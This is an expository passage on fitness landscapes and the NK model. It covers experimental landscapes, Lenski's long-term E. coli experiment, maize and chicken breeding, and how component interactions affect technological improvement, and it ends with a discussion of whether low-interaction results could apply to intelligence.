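Models of new genes, neutral drift and coevolution all assume that the possible states can be listed, however long the list. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that no such list can exist for evolution. Kauffman presents this thesis again in a 2019 lecture of the same name.

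Their argument starts from a contrast with physics. A physicist first defines a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in, and then looks for laws that determine how the system moves through it. For a planet, the states are combinations of position and momentum. In biology, the relevant variables include functions such as hearing or staying afloat, which did not exist until organisms evolved them.

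Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, an air-filled sac that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. On their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, which left a sac containing both air and water, and this happened to be a good starting point for controlling buoyancy. Once lungfish existed, swim bladders were in what Kauffman calls the adjacent possible, the set of new things that could arise next from what already exists. The swim bladder then extended the adjacent possible, since a worm or bacterium could now evolve to live inside it. Selection favoured the bladder because it helped fish float, not because it would house worms. They say that the bladder enabled the worm's evolution but did not cause it.

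They generalise from such cases. Any part of an organism has countless physical effects, but only those that help keep the organism alive count as the part's functions. Which other effects might become useful depends on organisms and environments that have not yet appeared. They conclude that the possible uses of a part have no definite number or order, so no algorithm could list them.

If this is right, no NK model can represent the appearance of new functions, because the modeller must choose the loci before the first step. A modeller who had seen lungfish but never a swim bladder would not have known to include a locus for buoyancy. Altenberg's growing genomes have the same limitation, because the 31 functions exist before the first gene is added.

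Longo and colleagues argue that using a larger space, or one that grows, would not capture evolutionary novelty, because the methods physicists have for doing this only add things of known kinds. Physicists already work with systems in which the number of particles varies, and in quantum field theory particles can appear spontaneously. But a new electron has the same properties as every other electron, so physicists can specify in advance what its arrival would add. Nobody could have specified hearing in this way before some of the jawbones of early vertebrates became the bones of the middle ear.

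Another reply is that every genome is a string of four chemical letters, so in principle one can list all possible genomes in order of length, including those of fish with swim bladders. Longo and colleagues accept that physics can describe the parts of an organism, but they deny that this description identifies the parts' functions, which depend on the whole organism and its ecosystem. Their argument supports the view that a genome has no fixed fitness, but it does not rule out a landscape over DNA sequences whose fitness values change with the ecosystem, as they do in the NKC model. Nobody could work out those values in advance, but that limits prediction and does not show that the possible genomes cannot be listed.

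A similar objection applies to the swim bladder example. Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name every existing human feature that might acquire a new use in the next three million years, and expect everyone to answer no. That answer shows how little we can foresee, but they claim more strongly that no such list is possible. They also support this claim by appealing to symmetry. Mathematicians can describe even an infinite space in a few words when it is regular, but evolution keeps breaking the regularities that such a description would need. This is a good reason to doubt that a short description of evolution's possibilities exists, but it doesn't prove that there is none.

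Even if their thesis is correct, it concerns novelty, not rising fitness. The swim bladder gave worms a new place to live, but a worm living there need not be fitter than its ancestors were elsewhere. The argument also gives no rate at which new possibilities appear, so we cannot use it to predict whether evolution will produce new functions faster or more slowly in future.

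## Do real organisms run out of improvements?

Biologists have looked for the limits of improvement in organisms as well as in models. They have built and tested every variant of short stretches of DNA, followed bacteria through tens of thousands of generations, and tracked crops and livestock through decades of selection.

### Building and scoring the variants

The first measured landscapes were very small. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2006 study of five mutations in an antibiotic-resistance gene, which can be combined in 32 ways. A bacterium could acquire them in 120 orders, but only 18 of those orders raised resistance at every step. Without sign epistasis, all 120 would have done so.

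In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured a landscape about 8,000 times larger. They chose nine neighbouring DNA letters that encode three amino acids of the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase in the bacterium *E. coli*. The antibiotic trimethoprim kills bacteria by blocking this enzyme, and mutations at these positions can make them resistant. Each position can hold any of four letters, which gives 4^9, or 262,144, variants.

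They used gene editing to write random letters into the nine positions, so that each cell carried one variant. Many variants produce an enzyme that doesn't work, so the cells also had a backup gene that kept them alive until the test began. The researchers then switched off the backup and grew all the cells together in a dose of trimethoprim that halves normal growth. They sequenced the DNA before and after to see which variants had become more common, and calculated how fast each had grown compared with the original gene. They repeated the test six times and measured the fitness of 99.7% of the variants.

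About 93% of the variants did not produce a working enzyme. Papkou and colleagues left out most of these, keeping only those one change away from a working variant. The connected landscape they analysed had 135,178 variants and 514 peaks. Of these peaks, 408 were less fit than the original gene and 74 were much fitter.

They then simulated a million adaptive walks from random starting points, in which larger improvements were more likely to spread. Although only 14% of the peaks were high, 76.5% of the walks ended on one. Those walks took 5.6 steps on average. In more realistic simulations, where several mutants could compete within a population, 73.1% of populations reached a high peak, half of them within about 4,900 generations.

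The high peaks were easy to reach largely because of the second of the three sites. All 74 high peaks had one of two chemically similar amino acids there, and 78% of the successful walks began by acquiring one of them. After that, almost every uphill path led to a high peak. Papkou and colleagues concluded that their result contradicts the NK model and other classical models, which predict that walks on rugged landscapes usually end on low peaks.

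### Is the enzyme typical?

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether this result holds more widely. They repeated the analysis on the enzyme and five other measured landscapes, including a yeast RNA gene, a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, and the part of the coronavirus spike that binds to human cells. The share of walks that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%, compared with about 25% on uncorrelated landscapes. All the measured landscapes were easier to climb than uncorrelated ones, but some only slightly.

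Li and Zhang also simulated NK landscapes with nine positions and four states at each. The share of walks that reached the highest 14% of peaks fell from 100% at K = 0 to 24.8% at K = 8. The enzyme's share, 76.5%, is within that range, so it is inconsistent with the NK model only at high K.

How rugged the enzyme landscape is depends on what it is compared with. It has 514 peaks, which Papkou and colleagues thought was about as many as an uncorrelated landscape would have. Li and Zhang shuffled the measured fitness values at random among the variants and found 5,913 peaks on average, so the real landscape has 9% as many. When they shuffled only the working variants, which they considered the fairer test, they found 1,487 peaks, which raises the share to 35%.

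They also compared the enzyme landscape with a simple model in which each position has a fixed effect and each variant gets a random bonus or penalty. When the model had a similar share of peaks, walks reached high peaks more often in the model than on the enzyme landscape.

Papkou and colleagues also pointed to the large basins of the high peaks. They counted a variant as part of a peak's basin if at least one uphill path led from it to the peak, even if most walks from it ended elsewhere. By this measure, a typical high peak's basin covered 69% of the landscape. But Srivastava and colleagues report that the average peak's basin covers about 53% of a large uncorrelated landscape with four states per locus, so large basins of this kind do not show that a landscape is smooth.

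### Landscapes that are close to random

Other measured landscapes look much more like the high-K case. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) studied short DNA sites where the proteins CRP, Fis and IHF attach to switch genes on or off. They randomised eight letters of each site and placed it next to a gene that makes cells glow. The more strongly the protein bound to the site, the less the cell glowed. They sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced each group to identify its variants. An earlier study from the same group, *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* (2024), used this method for a fourth protein, TetR.

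In the table, a high peak for the enzyme is one in the top 14% of peaks. For the binding sites, it is a peak stronger than a naturally occurring site.

| Landscape | Variants | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling | High peaks, share of all peaks | Walks reaching a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme, working variants and neighbours | 135,178 | 514 | 5,913 | 14% | 76% |
| Enzyme, all measured variants | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 | 14% | 69% |
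| TetR site | 17,851 | 2,092 | 2,721 | 3% | 20% |
| CRP site | 31,975 | 2,154 | 2,308 | 3% | 10% |
| Fis site | 43,222 | 2,312 | 2,405 | 7% | 15% |
| IHF site | 41,325 | 2,453 | 2,373 | 8% | 13% |

The CRP, Fis and IHF landscapes have almost as many peaks as their shuffled versions, and most walks on them end at a site weaker than the natural one. Even so, these walks reached high peaks nearly three times as often as walks on the shuffled landscapes. Drift can sometimes move a small population downhill, and in simulated populations of 100 individuals it raised the share that reached a high peak to between 18% and 21%. Greedy walks did slightly worse than ordinary ones.

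Missing data make these results less certain. Westmann and colleagues had reliable measurements for only 49% to 66% of the possible variants, and the TetR study for 27%. A variant wrongly looks like a peak if its only fitter neighbour is missing. In *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, Huang, Zhou and Li (2025) deleted half the variants from simulated NK landscapes to test the effect of gaps. This lowered their measure of the global peak's accessibility from 0.67 to 0.32. The binding-site landscapes may therefore be easier to climb than they appear. Huang and colleagues have also collected 155 landscapes without gaps, covering 2.2 million variants, which should make broader comparisons possible.

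Measurement error can also create false peaks, especially among variants that barely differ. This may be why the enzyme landscape had 4,055 peaks when Li and Zhang included all the variants that don't work, but only 514 when they left most of them out.

### What value of K do real genes have?

The amount of reciprocal sign epistasis gives a rough estimate of K. Ghafari and colleagues derive a formula for unstructured landscapes that links the share of pairs of mutations that show it to γ, the correlation of fitness effects:

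share = (2/π) × arcsin((1 − γ)/2).

The share is one third on an uncorrelated landscape, where γ is 0. In the enzyme landscape it is 12.5%, which gives a γ of about 0.61. An NK landscape with nine loci has this γ when K is about 3, out of a maximum of 8. Papkou and colleagues report shares of 8% to 22% for other complete landscapes, which would correspond to K between about 2 and 5 if those landscapes also had nine loci.

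This estimate is crude because the formula assumes normally distributed fitness values, whereas most of the enzyme's variants do not work at all. But Papkou and colleagues also found that interactions among no more than three positions account for 93% of the variation in fitness, which also suggests an intermediate K. In an NK landscape with K = 2, such interactions would account for all of it.

These values of K probably don't apply to a whole genome. The nine letters encode neighbouring amino acids inside the enzyme's binding pocket, where strong interactions are likely, whereas two genes with unrelated functions may hardly interact. The landscapes are also too small to test the complexity catastrophe, which is a prediction about what happens as N grows.

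Landscapes this small also can't show that an organism has run out of improvements. A peak in the enzyme study is a variant fitter than its 27 neighbours. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million DNA letters, so it has nearly 14 million neighbours that differ by one letter. A population stuck at these nine positions could still improve through changes almost anywhere else in the genome. Peaks also depend on the environment. Only some of the variants at the enzyme's high peaks resist a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, so a change of drug would give some of these populations new room to improve.

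### Decades of bacterial evolution

The longest experiment on whole organisms began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every morning, researchers move a random 1% of each population, about five million bacteria, into a new flask of fresh liquid with a fixed amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out and they stop growing.

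The researchers regularly freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against the ancestor. Fitness is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. If the ancestor doubles five times while the evolved bacteria double eight times, the evolved bacteria have a fitness of 1.6.

Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Lenski and a colleague described the early data in 1994 with a hyperbola, a curve that levels off at a ceiling. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found that a power law, which has no ceiling, fitted 50,000 generations of data better. Baake, González Casanova and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment*, give the fitted formula as

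fitness = (1 + 0.0051 × generations)^(1/10.4).

The table compares this power law with a hyperbola chosen to agree with it at 5,000 and 50,000 generations.

| Generation | Power law | Hyperbola with a ceiling of 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 20,000 | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 100,000 | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.27 | 1.78 |

Over the first 50,000 generations, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.07. Wiser and colleagues could tell such curves apart only because they had many measurements. They also showed that a power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations predicted the later data well, while a hyperbola predicted too little improvement. Lenski's group reported in 2015 that fitness was still rising at 60,000 generations. The experiment passed 75,000 generations in 2022.

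The power law has no upper limit, but that does not prove that the bacteria's fitness can increase forever. According to the power law, they would need about 265,000 generations to reach a fitness of 2, which is roughly 110 years from the start of the experiment. A fitness of 3 would take 18 million generations, or more than 7,000 years. A fitness of 10 would take about two billion years, and the bacteria would then have to divide about every five or six minutes, faster than any known bacterium. The power law must therefore fail at some point, but perhaps not for a very long time.

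After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The citrate had been in the liquid from the start. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen samples of this population, the ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. This suggests that earlier mutations had made it possible, so epistasis can help a new function evolve as well as prevent it.

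### Many models fit the same curve

*The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (Good and Desai, 2014) examines what can be inferred about the landscape from the slowdown, using six populations with complete records and normal mutation rates. Nearly two thirds of the fitness gained in 50,000 generations came in the first 5,000.

They found that several very different models could produce this curve. In one, mutations don't interact at all, but the genome has a limited supply of beneficial ones. The most useful mutations spread first, and progress slows as the supply runs out. To match the data, the model needs a few mutations with large effects and many more with small ones, with the number roughly doubling each time the effect halves.

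This model has a fitness ceiling, but it can closely match a curve that has none. Mutations too small to have spread within 50,000 generations hardly affect the fitness record, but they raise the ceiling. In an approximate version of the model, extending the range of mutations to include ones ten times smaller raises the ceiling by about a third of all the fitness gained so far. Repeating this many times would not noticeably change the first 50,000 generations. We therefore can't tell from the fitness record alone whether the ceiling is very high or doesn't exist.

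The uncorrelated landscape can also produce the observed curve if the random fitness values follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. The curve therefore fits both a model with no interactions and one where every locus affects every other.

In *The diversity of evolutionary dynamics on epistatic versus non-epistatic fitness landscapes*, McCandlish, Otwinowski and Plotkin (2014) prove more generally that a landscape without epistasis can exactly reproduce the average fitness curve of any finite landscape, if mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time. Under that condition, average fitness approaches its final value as a sum of exponential curves. A landscape without epistasis produces one such curve for each locus, so one can match the sum by choosing the effects and mutation rates of enough loci.

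A landscape without epistasis may need 1,023 loci to match the average fitness curve of a 10-locus landscape exactly, but it needs far fewer to match it closely. McCandlish and colleagues simulated evolution on NK landscapes with 10 loci and fitted the resulting curves with non-epistatic landscapes that also had 10 loci. Even at K = 9, the largest error averaged less than 0.4% of the total range in fitness. An average fitness curve is therefore almost useless for estimating K. The number of accumulated mutations and the differences between replicate populations are more informative.

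Good and Desai used mutation counts to narrow the possibilities. By generation 40,000, the bacteria had about 60 mutations each, of which probably fewer than 30 were neutral. An approximate calculation for the uncorrelated landscape predicts only six or seven beneficial mutations by then, because they become rare so quickly. Good and Desai's simulations also failed to match the real counts. This is strong evidence that the genome as a whole does not behave like an NK landscape with K = N − 1.

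| Model | Average fitness | Number of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Limited supply, no interactions | Fits | Simple version does not fit |
| Uncorrelated landscape | Fits | Does not fit |
| Benefits shrink as fitness rises | Fits | Fits roughly, if very large effects are excluded |
| Constant supply after generation 10,000 | Fits from then on | Fits from then on |

The last model in the table covers only the period after the first 10,000 generations. It assumes a constant supply of improvements, so fitness rises in a straight line by about 0.2% per 1,000 generations. This was statistically consistent with the data from the remaining 40,000 generations. Most of the evidence for a slowdown therefore comes from the early part of the experiment, and the later part on its own doesn't show whether progress is still slowing. Slow but continuing gains would also be expected on a landscape with an exponentially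 long climb.

### Diminishing returns

Diminishing-returns epistasis means that a beneficial mutation helps less in an organism that is already fit. Papkou and colleagues found it among the fittest variants of their enzyme, and *How far can you go* (2026) notes that it is usual when researchers improve proteins. Baake and colleagues assume that Lenski's bacteria follow a simple version of this rule. Under the fitted power law in their most basic model, a mutation at a fitness of 1.7 adds only about 11% as much as it would have added to the ancestor.

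Part of the slowdown comes from the experiment's design. Faster-growing bacteria use up the day's glucose sooner, so a better mutant has less time each day to outgrow the others. Baake and colleagues show that this would slow the gains in fitness even if every mutation added the same amount. Without diminishing returns, however, fitness would grow with the square root of time, much faster than it did.

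Diminishing returns can arise when fitness levels off as a trait increases, for example because an enzyme already processes nearly all the available food. But they can also come from many small interactions that don't follow this pattern. A fit organism owes some of its fitness to parts that happen to work well together. A new mutation replaces some of these combinations with ones that are on average no better than chance, so fitter organisms tend to lose more from the change.

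In an NK model with 100 loci and K = 9, one mutation redraws about 10 of the 100 contributions to fitness. If fitness is 0.5, those 10 contributions average 0.5 before and after, so mutations don't change fitness on average. If fitness is 0.7, their average falls from 0.7 to 0.5, which lowers fitness by 0.02. If each contribution starts at about 0.7, the chance that a mutation is beneficial is a little over 1%, compared with 50% at a fitness of 0.5. This happens even though the model has no rule that makes mutations less useful in fit organisms, since every table entry is an independent random number.

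Good and Desai similarly note that on the uncorrelated landscape, the effect of any particular mutation is unpredictable, but the overall supply of improvements depends only on current fitness. A smooth slowdown can therefore come from a landscape full of irregular interactions, as well as from one where the good mutations run out.

### A century of selection on maize

Breeders' records show how long selection can keep changing a trait when many genes affect it. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, starting with 163 ears of one variety. Each generation, breeders analysed the kernels and planted seed from the most extreme ears. In the line selected for high oil, the oil content rose from about 5% to more than 20% over roughly 100 generations. In the line selected for low oil, it fell almost to zero.

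To find the genes responsible, Cathy Laurie and colleagues crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines from generation 70. They let the descendants mate at random for 10 generations, to break up blocks of neighbouring genes, and then bred 500 lines from them. In 2004 they reported about 50 regions of the genome that affected oil content. These accounted for only about half the genetic variation, so there were probably more. Most effects were small and largely additive, as they would be at K close to 0. The researchers concluded that the large number of regions explained the smooth, sustained response.

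This is consistent with the K = 0 landscape, even though the entire climb there raises average fitness by only 0.167, because breeders compare progress with the variation in the starting population, which shrinks as the number of loci grows. On an average K = 0 landscape with 100 loci, random strings have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the peak is roughly 8 standard deviations above the mean. The distance grows to about 26 standard deviations with 1,000 loci and about 82 with 10,000. Practically no individual in the starting population comes close to the peak, but selection and recombination can reach it by combining helpful variants that different individuals already carry, while new mutations add to the supply.

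Livestock have responded similarly. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised meat chickens from strains dating from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At 56 days, the birds weighed an average of 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Weight at that age therefore rose by a little over 3% a year in both periods, with no clear slowdown.

However, these breeders selected for particular traits, not for fitness in Wright's or Kauffman's sense. Fast-growing chickens are prone to leg and heart problems, and breeders have to limit how much the parent birds eat to keep them healthy and fertile. A farmer may count the extra weight as an improvement even though the birds would do worse in the wild. Sustained gains in one trait therefore don't show that a whole organism can keep improving.

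The oil content of a maize kernel has a limit, because it can't exceed 100% and a seedling also needs protein and starch to grow. The high-oil maize still responded to selection for about a century, so a long response doesn't show that a trait has no limit.

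## Do technologies improve faster when their parts interact less?

Engineers also improve complicated things by changing a part and testing the result. Researchers in economics and management have used the NK model to study firms, products and factories. In these studies a locus is a design choice, such as the material of a turbine blade, and its states are the available options. Fitness is performance, profit or low cost. A step is a change that the designer keeps only if it helps, and K is the number of other choices that affect how well each choice works. Designers, unlike a mutating population, can choose which changes to try and can redesign a product so that its parts interact less.

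The management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied the idea to firms in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). The loci in his model are attributes of an organisation. When the attributes interact, firms that start out differently climb to different peaks, so a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect on its later form. Tightly coupled firms, whose attributes interact strongly, often fail when the environment changes, and their survival depends heavily on successful reorganisation. Loosely coupled firms can adapt through small changes. These results come from simulated firms, so they illustrate the theory without testing it.

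### Evidence from patents

In 2001, Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson looked for the effect of interdependence in US patents. They treated each invention as a combination of components, represented by the technical subclasses the patent office had assigned to it. Their sample was the 17,264 patents granted in May and June 1990, and they measured an invention's usefulness by how many later patents cited it.

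Patents don't list which components depend on each other, so Fleming and Sorenson inferred this from two centuries of patent records. They assumed that a subclass was easy to recombine, and therefore fairly independent, if inventors had combined it with many different partners. They measured a subclass's ease of recombination as the number of different subclasses it had appeared with, divided by the number of earlier patents in it. An invention's interdependence is one divided by the average ease of its subclasses.

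For example, a subclass that appeared in 100 patents, always with the same two others, has an ease of 0.02. A subclass that appeared in 100 patents with two new partners each time has an ease of 2. An invention would have an interdependence of 50 if all its subclasses had an ease of 0.02, and 0.5 if they all had an ease of 2.

Watanabe and Takagi (2021) report in *NK model-based analysis of technological trajectories* that Fleming and Sorenson's results supported the prediction that intermediate interdependence is best, but only partially supported a similar prediction about K divided by N.

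This resembles Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, where adaptive walks reached the highest fitness at K = 2 to 4. However, the patent measure does not count each component's partners, so an intermediate value does not correspond to any particular K. The causes may also differ. In the NK model, fitness first rises with K because each locus has more table entries to draw from, whereas real components may do something together that neither does alone.

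Inventors also rarely patent designs that don't work. If strongly interdependent designs fail more often, the number of citations per patent understates how much interdependence hinders invention.

Ganco (2017), in *NK model as a representation of innovative search*, tested a fuller set of the model's predictions on patents. The fit was imperfect, but better than earlier mixed results had suggested. According to Watanabe and Takagi, Ganco also found that intermediate interdependence was best, using a measure designed for a single industry. For each subclass, this measure is the average number of other subclasses its patents also belong to. It gives both subclasses in the example above a value of 2, while Fleming and Sorenson's measure gives them values that differ by a factor of 100. Ganco's agreement with Fleming and Sorenson is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

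Watanabe and Takagi applied Ganco's measure to 4,032 US patents on computer graphics from 1975 to 2015. They traced the main paths through the citations, meaning the chains that connect the most pairs of earlier and later patents. The K values of patents on these paths clustered in the middle of the range, with a variance of 0.58, compared with 2.99 for all the patents. K divided by N showed no significant clustering. But patents tend to cite others on the same subject, which often share their subclasses, so patents on a main path might have similar K values even if interdependence had no effect on success.

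*Recombinant Search* (Bardhi and Callander, 2026) gives another reason to expect small steps. In its theoretical model, researchers use the results of earlier ideas to predict how well a new one will work. They can make large changes, but they take small steps because distant combinations are hard to predict. Their best strategy at the frontier is to combine a familiar idea from one field with a new idea from another, advancing in at most one field at a time. Bardhi and Callander report that this matches patterns in patents, drug discovery and scientific citations.

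### Why interactions slow the fall in costs

The cost of making a product often falls by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In 1986 John Muth showed that random search for better methods could produce this pattern for a technology with one component. Kauffman and three economists extended the idea in 2000 to production processes with many interacting components, and simulated the results. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues simplified that model enough to derive how fast costs fall.

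The derivation is simplest for a single component whose cost, c, lies between 0 and 1. At each attempt, the engineer draws a new cost at random from that range and keeps it only if it is lower. The chance of success is therefore c, and a success halves the cost on average, so the expected reduction per attempt is c²/2. Cost then falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. Starting from a cost of 1, the exact average is 1/(1 + t).

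Now suppose that changing one component requires changing d − 1 others, so each attempt redraws d costs. The engineer accepts the change only if the total for those d components falls. If their current total is C, and C is no more than 1, then:

- the chance of success is C^d/d!, because all the new costs must be low enough together;
- a successful attempt lowers the total by C/(d + 1) on average;
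- the expected reduction per attempt is therefore C^(d+1)/(d + 1)!.

When C is 0.1, one attempt in 10 succeeds if d = 1, but only one in 6,000 if d = 3. Solving the equation for the expected reduction gives a cost that eventually falls in proportion to

t^(−1/d).

In the NK model, d corresponds to K + 1, the average number of contributions that a single change redraws. The table shows how much more effort each further reduction takes.

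| Components redrawn per attempt (d) | Cost after doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 87% | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

In industry, each doubling of production typically brings cost down to about 80% of its previous level, close to the row for d = 3. This doesn't show that real components interact in threes, because the exponent is 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The table assumes γ = 1, but an industry with d = 1 and γ = 3 would have the same curve. McNerney and colleagues note that γ is hard to measure separately, and that production is only a rough proxy for the number of attempts.

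The number of components does not affect the exponent, but a technology with more components takes longer to start following the power law. Durrett and Limic similarly found that adding loci at a fixed K does not lower the peaks.

### No floor, whatever the number of interactions

In the model, each component has an unlimited supply of possible versions, with costs that can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is always some chance of an improvement. The search also cannot get trapped at a local peak, because an engineer who fails can redraw the same components and get new costs.

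Improvement therefore never ends for any value of d, even when every component affects every other. Fewer interactions make it faster, but it is endless only because the model allows costs to approach zero. If raw materials set a minimum cost equal to 10% of the original, the power law would apply only to the other 90%, and the total cost would level off at 10% of the original.

When some components have more connections than others, the slowest one to improve eventually determines the overall pace. A component can improve through a change to itself or to any component that affects it, and its speed depends on which of these changes redraws the fewest costs. In one simulation with seven components, that minimum was four costs for the slowest component and two for the next slowest. The slowest component came to account for most of the total cost, which then fell with an exponent of 1/4. Its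 improvements were rare but large, so the total cost fell in sudden drops separated by long pauses. Several equally slow components would have made the decline smoother, because they would have improved at different times.

This suggests that a designer should look for the component that is hardest to change on its own, not just reduce the average number of connections. But the result assumes that engineers try changes at random and never alter the pattern of connections.

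### A test across 27 technologies

*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) tested the prediction that more interactions slow improvement, using 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. These technologies improve exponentially over time, which fits the power law if the number of attempts also grows exponentially. For example, if attempts increase by 30% a year, performance per dollar rises by 30% a year when d = 1, 9% when d = 3 and 2.7% when d = 10.

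A direct test would use design structure matrices, in which engineers mark which components each change affects. Basnet and Magee knew of only one such matrix for a technology with a known rate of improvement, so they searched each technology's 100 most-cited patents for six words that often accompany descriptions of interactions: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome".

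Technologies with fewer interaction words improved faster. The inverse of the word count had a correlation of 0.56 with the improvement rate and accounted for about 31% of the variation in rates. A preprint of the study, *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), lists aircraft and electric power transmission as having the most of these words, and CT scanners and superconductors as having the fewest. The correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of 14 technologies, so it doesn't depend on one or two unusual cases.

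The word count is the weak point, because "fail" and "disadvantage" can describe any persistent difficulty, and patents in a slow-moving field may contain these words more often simply because its difficulties remain unsolved. The correlation therefore supports the prediction but doesn't establish that interactions cause slower improvement. Basnet and Magee also point out in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) that earlier models, including McNerney and colleagues', leave out the exchange of ideas between science and technology, which they consider essential for explaining improvement.

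Testing directly whether technologies improve faster when their parts interact less still requires better data. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (2025) examines which innovations changed the cost of solar power. It notes that using its method to predict future costs would require a model of how the components interact, perhaps based on a design structure matrix.

### Lowering K on purpose

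Modular design divides a product into parts that interact only through agreed connections, or interfaces. Engineers can then change one module without redesigning the others, so modularity is a deliberate way of lowering K.

Suppose a product involves eight yes-or-no choices, two for the interface and three for each of two modules, giving 256 possible designs. If each choice in a module depends on the module's other two choices and on both interface choices, then K is 4 for the module choices. Fixing the interface reduces K to 2. Two teams can then work separately, each testing the eight versions of its own module, and find the best design with that interface in 16 tests.

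Fixing the interface, however, rules out 192 of the 256 designs. If the best design is equally likely to use any of the four possible interfaces, there is a 75% chance that this rules it out. The teams could find the best of all 256 designs in 64 tests by repeating their tests for every interface, but they would have to redesign both modules each time.

Fleming and Sorenson describe this trade-off in *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. Sun Microsystems built workstations from standard microprocessors, which made it relatively easy to produce working systems. For years, its machines were slower than those of Apollo Computer, whose customised parts worked more closely together. But Apollo struggled to keep innovating at the same pace, and Sun eventually overtook it. Modular products are also easier for rivals to copy, so a company that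 improves its product quickly may still lose its lead.

Physics limits how far designers can lower K. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with high-power machines. Chip designers can isolate components electrically because the signals carry very little power. In a high-power machine, parts must match one another closely to transfer energy efficiently, and side effects such as heat are large. Limits on weight and space also push designers to give one part several jobs, which adds interactions.

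Designers who can change a technology's architecture can also change its K. Zeijen, Marengo and Brusoni (2023), in *Search and Performance in Ecosystems*, argue that digital technologies increasingly let firms redesign product architectures that management theory had treated as stable.

### Is the laser a low-epistasis invention?

*The computational complexity of progress*, a 2022 essay from the blog Telescopic Turnip, applies epistasis to the history of inventions. It calls the laser a low-epistasis case and neural networks a "high-epistasis labyrinth". The study of black-body radiation led to quantum mechanics, then to the maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser, and then to the first lasers. The essay argues that each step followed logically from the last and needed no outside economic advance. Neural networks, by contrast, stalled until video games created a market for cheap graphics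 cards, which happened to suit them.

The classification does not fit the essay's own account of epistasis. The essay's example of strong epistasis is the eye and the optic nerve, since neither is much use without the other. A typical laser also has parts that depend on each other. It needs a material that amplifies light, a source of energy, and mirrors that send the light back through the material. Mirrors alone produce no beam, and neither does the material without enough energy. Changing the material can also change the wavelength, so the old mirrors may no longer work.

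According to the essay, the two histories differed in how predictable they were and how much they depended on events elsewhere. But engineers can sometimes work out a tightly coupled design from theory. In Hewlett-Packard's inkjet printer, for example, the ink, heating elements and electrical pulses all had to suit one another, and Fleming and Sorenson credit the printer's success to an understanding of the physics of superheated liquids. A design with independent parts, on the other hand, may be delayed for decades until one of them becomes affordable.

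The labyrinth comparison doesn't show that K is high either. The essay takes it from Kaznatcheev's work on landscapes where the path to the peak is long and winding, and such paths exist even at K = 2.

Large neural networks were impractical without the cheap computing that graphics cards provided. This is an interaction between a technique and its hardware, and it doesn't show how strongly the techniques within an AI system interact. To compare lasers with neural networks, researchers would need to make the same change in many versions of each and record how often its effect switched between helpful and harmful.

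## What would have to be true for low-K results to apply to intelligence?

Small improvements add up over a long climb on a low-K landscape, which suggests an argument about intelligence. A mind, whether a brain or a computer program, has many parts. If those parts interact only weakly, then improving them one at a time should keep raising intelligence, with few poor local peaks to stop the climb. For this to follow from the NK model, five things would have to be true:

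1. One measure of intelligence ranks all the possible designs.
2. The parts of a design interact weakly.
3. Improvements come in small steps, and someone can reliably test whether each one helps.
4. Useful new parts keep arriving.
5. The gains stay large enough to matter.

A long series of improvements requires only that versions of a system can be ranked from worse to better, that the system's parts interact weakly, and that tests reliably show which version is better. Open-ended improvement also requires new parts and gains that last. Each condition has defenders and critics, most of whom were not writing about the NK model.

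### One scale of intelligence

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu defends a single ranking for people. He explains that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, or g, is the number that best summarises these correlated scores. Different sets of tests give different versions of g, which correlate at about 0.7 to 0.8. The psychologist James Flynn, whom Hsu quotes, objects that these correlations hold only within one social setting. During the 20th century, some mental skills improved greatly while others hardly changed.

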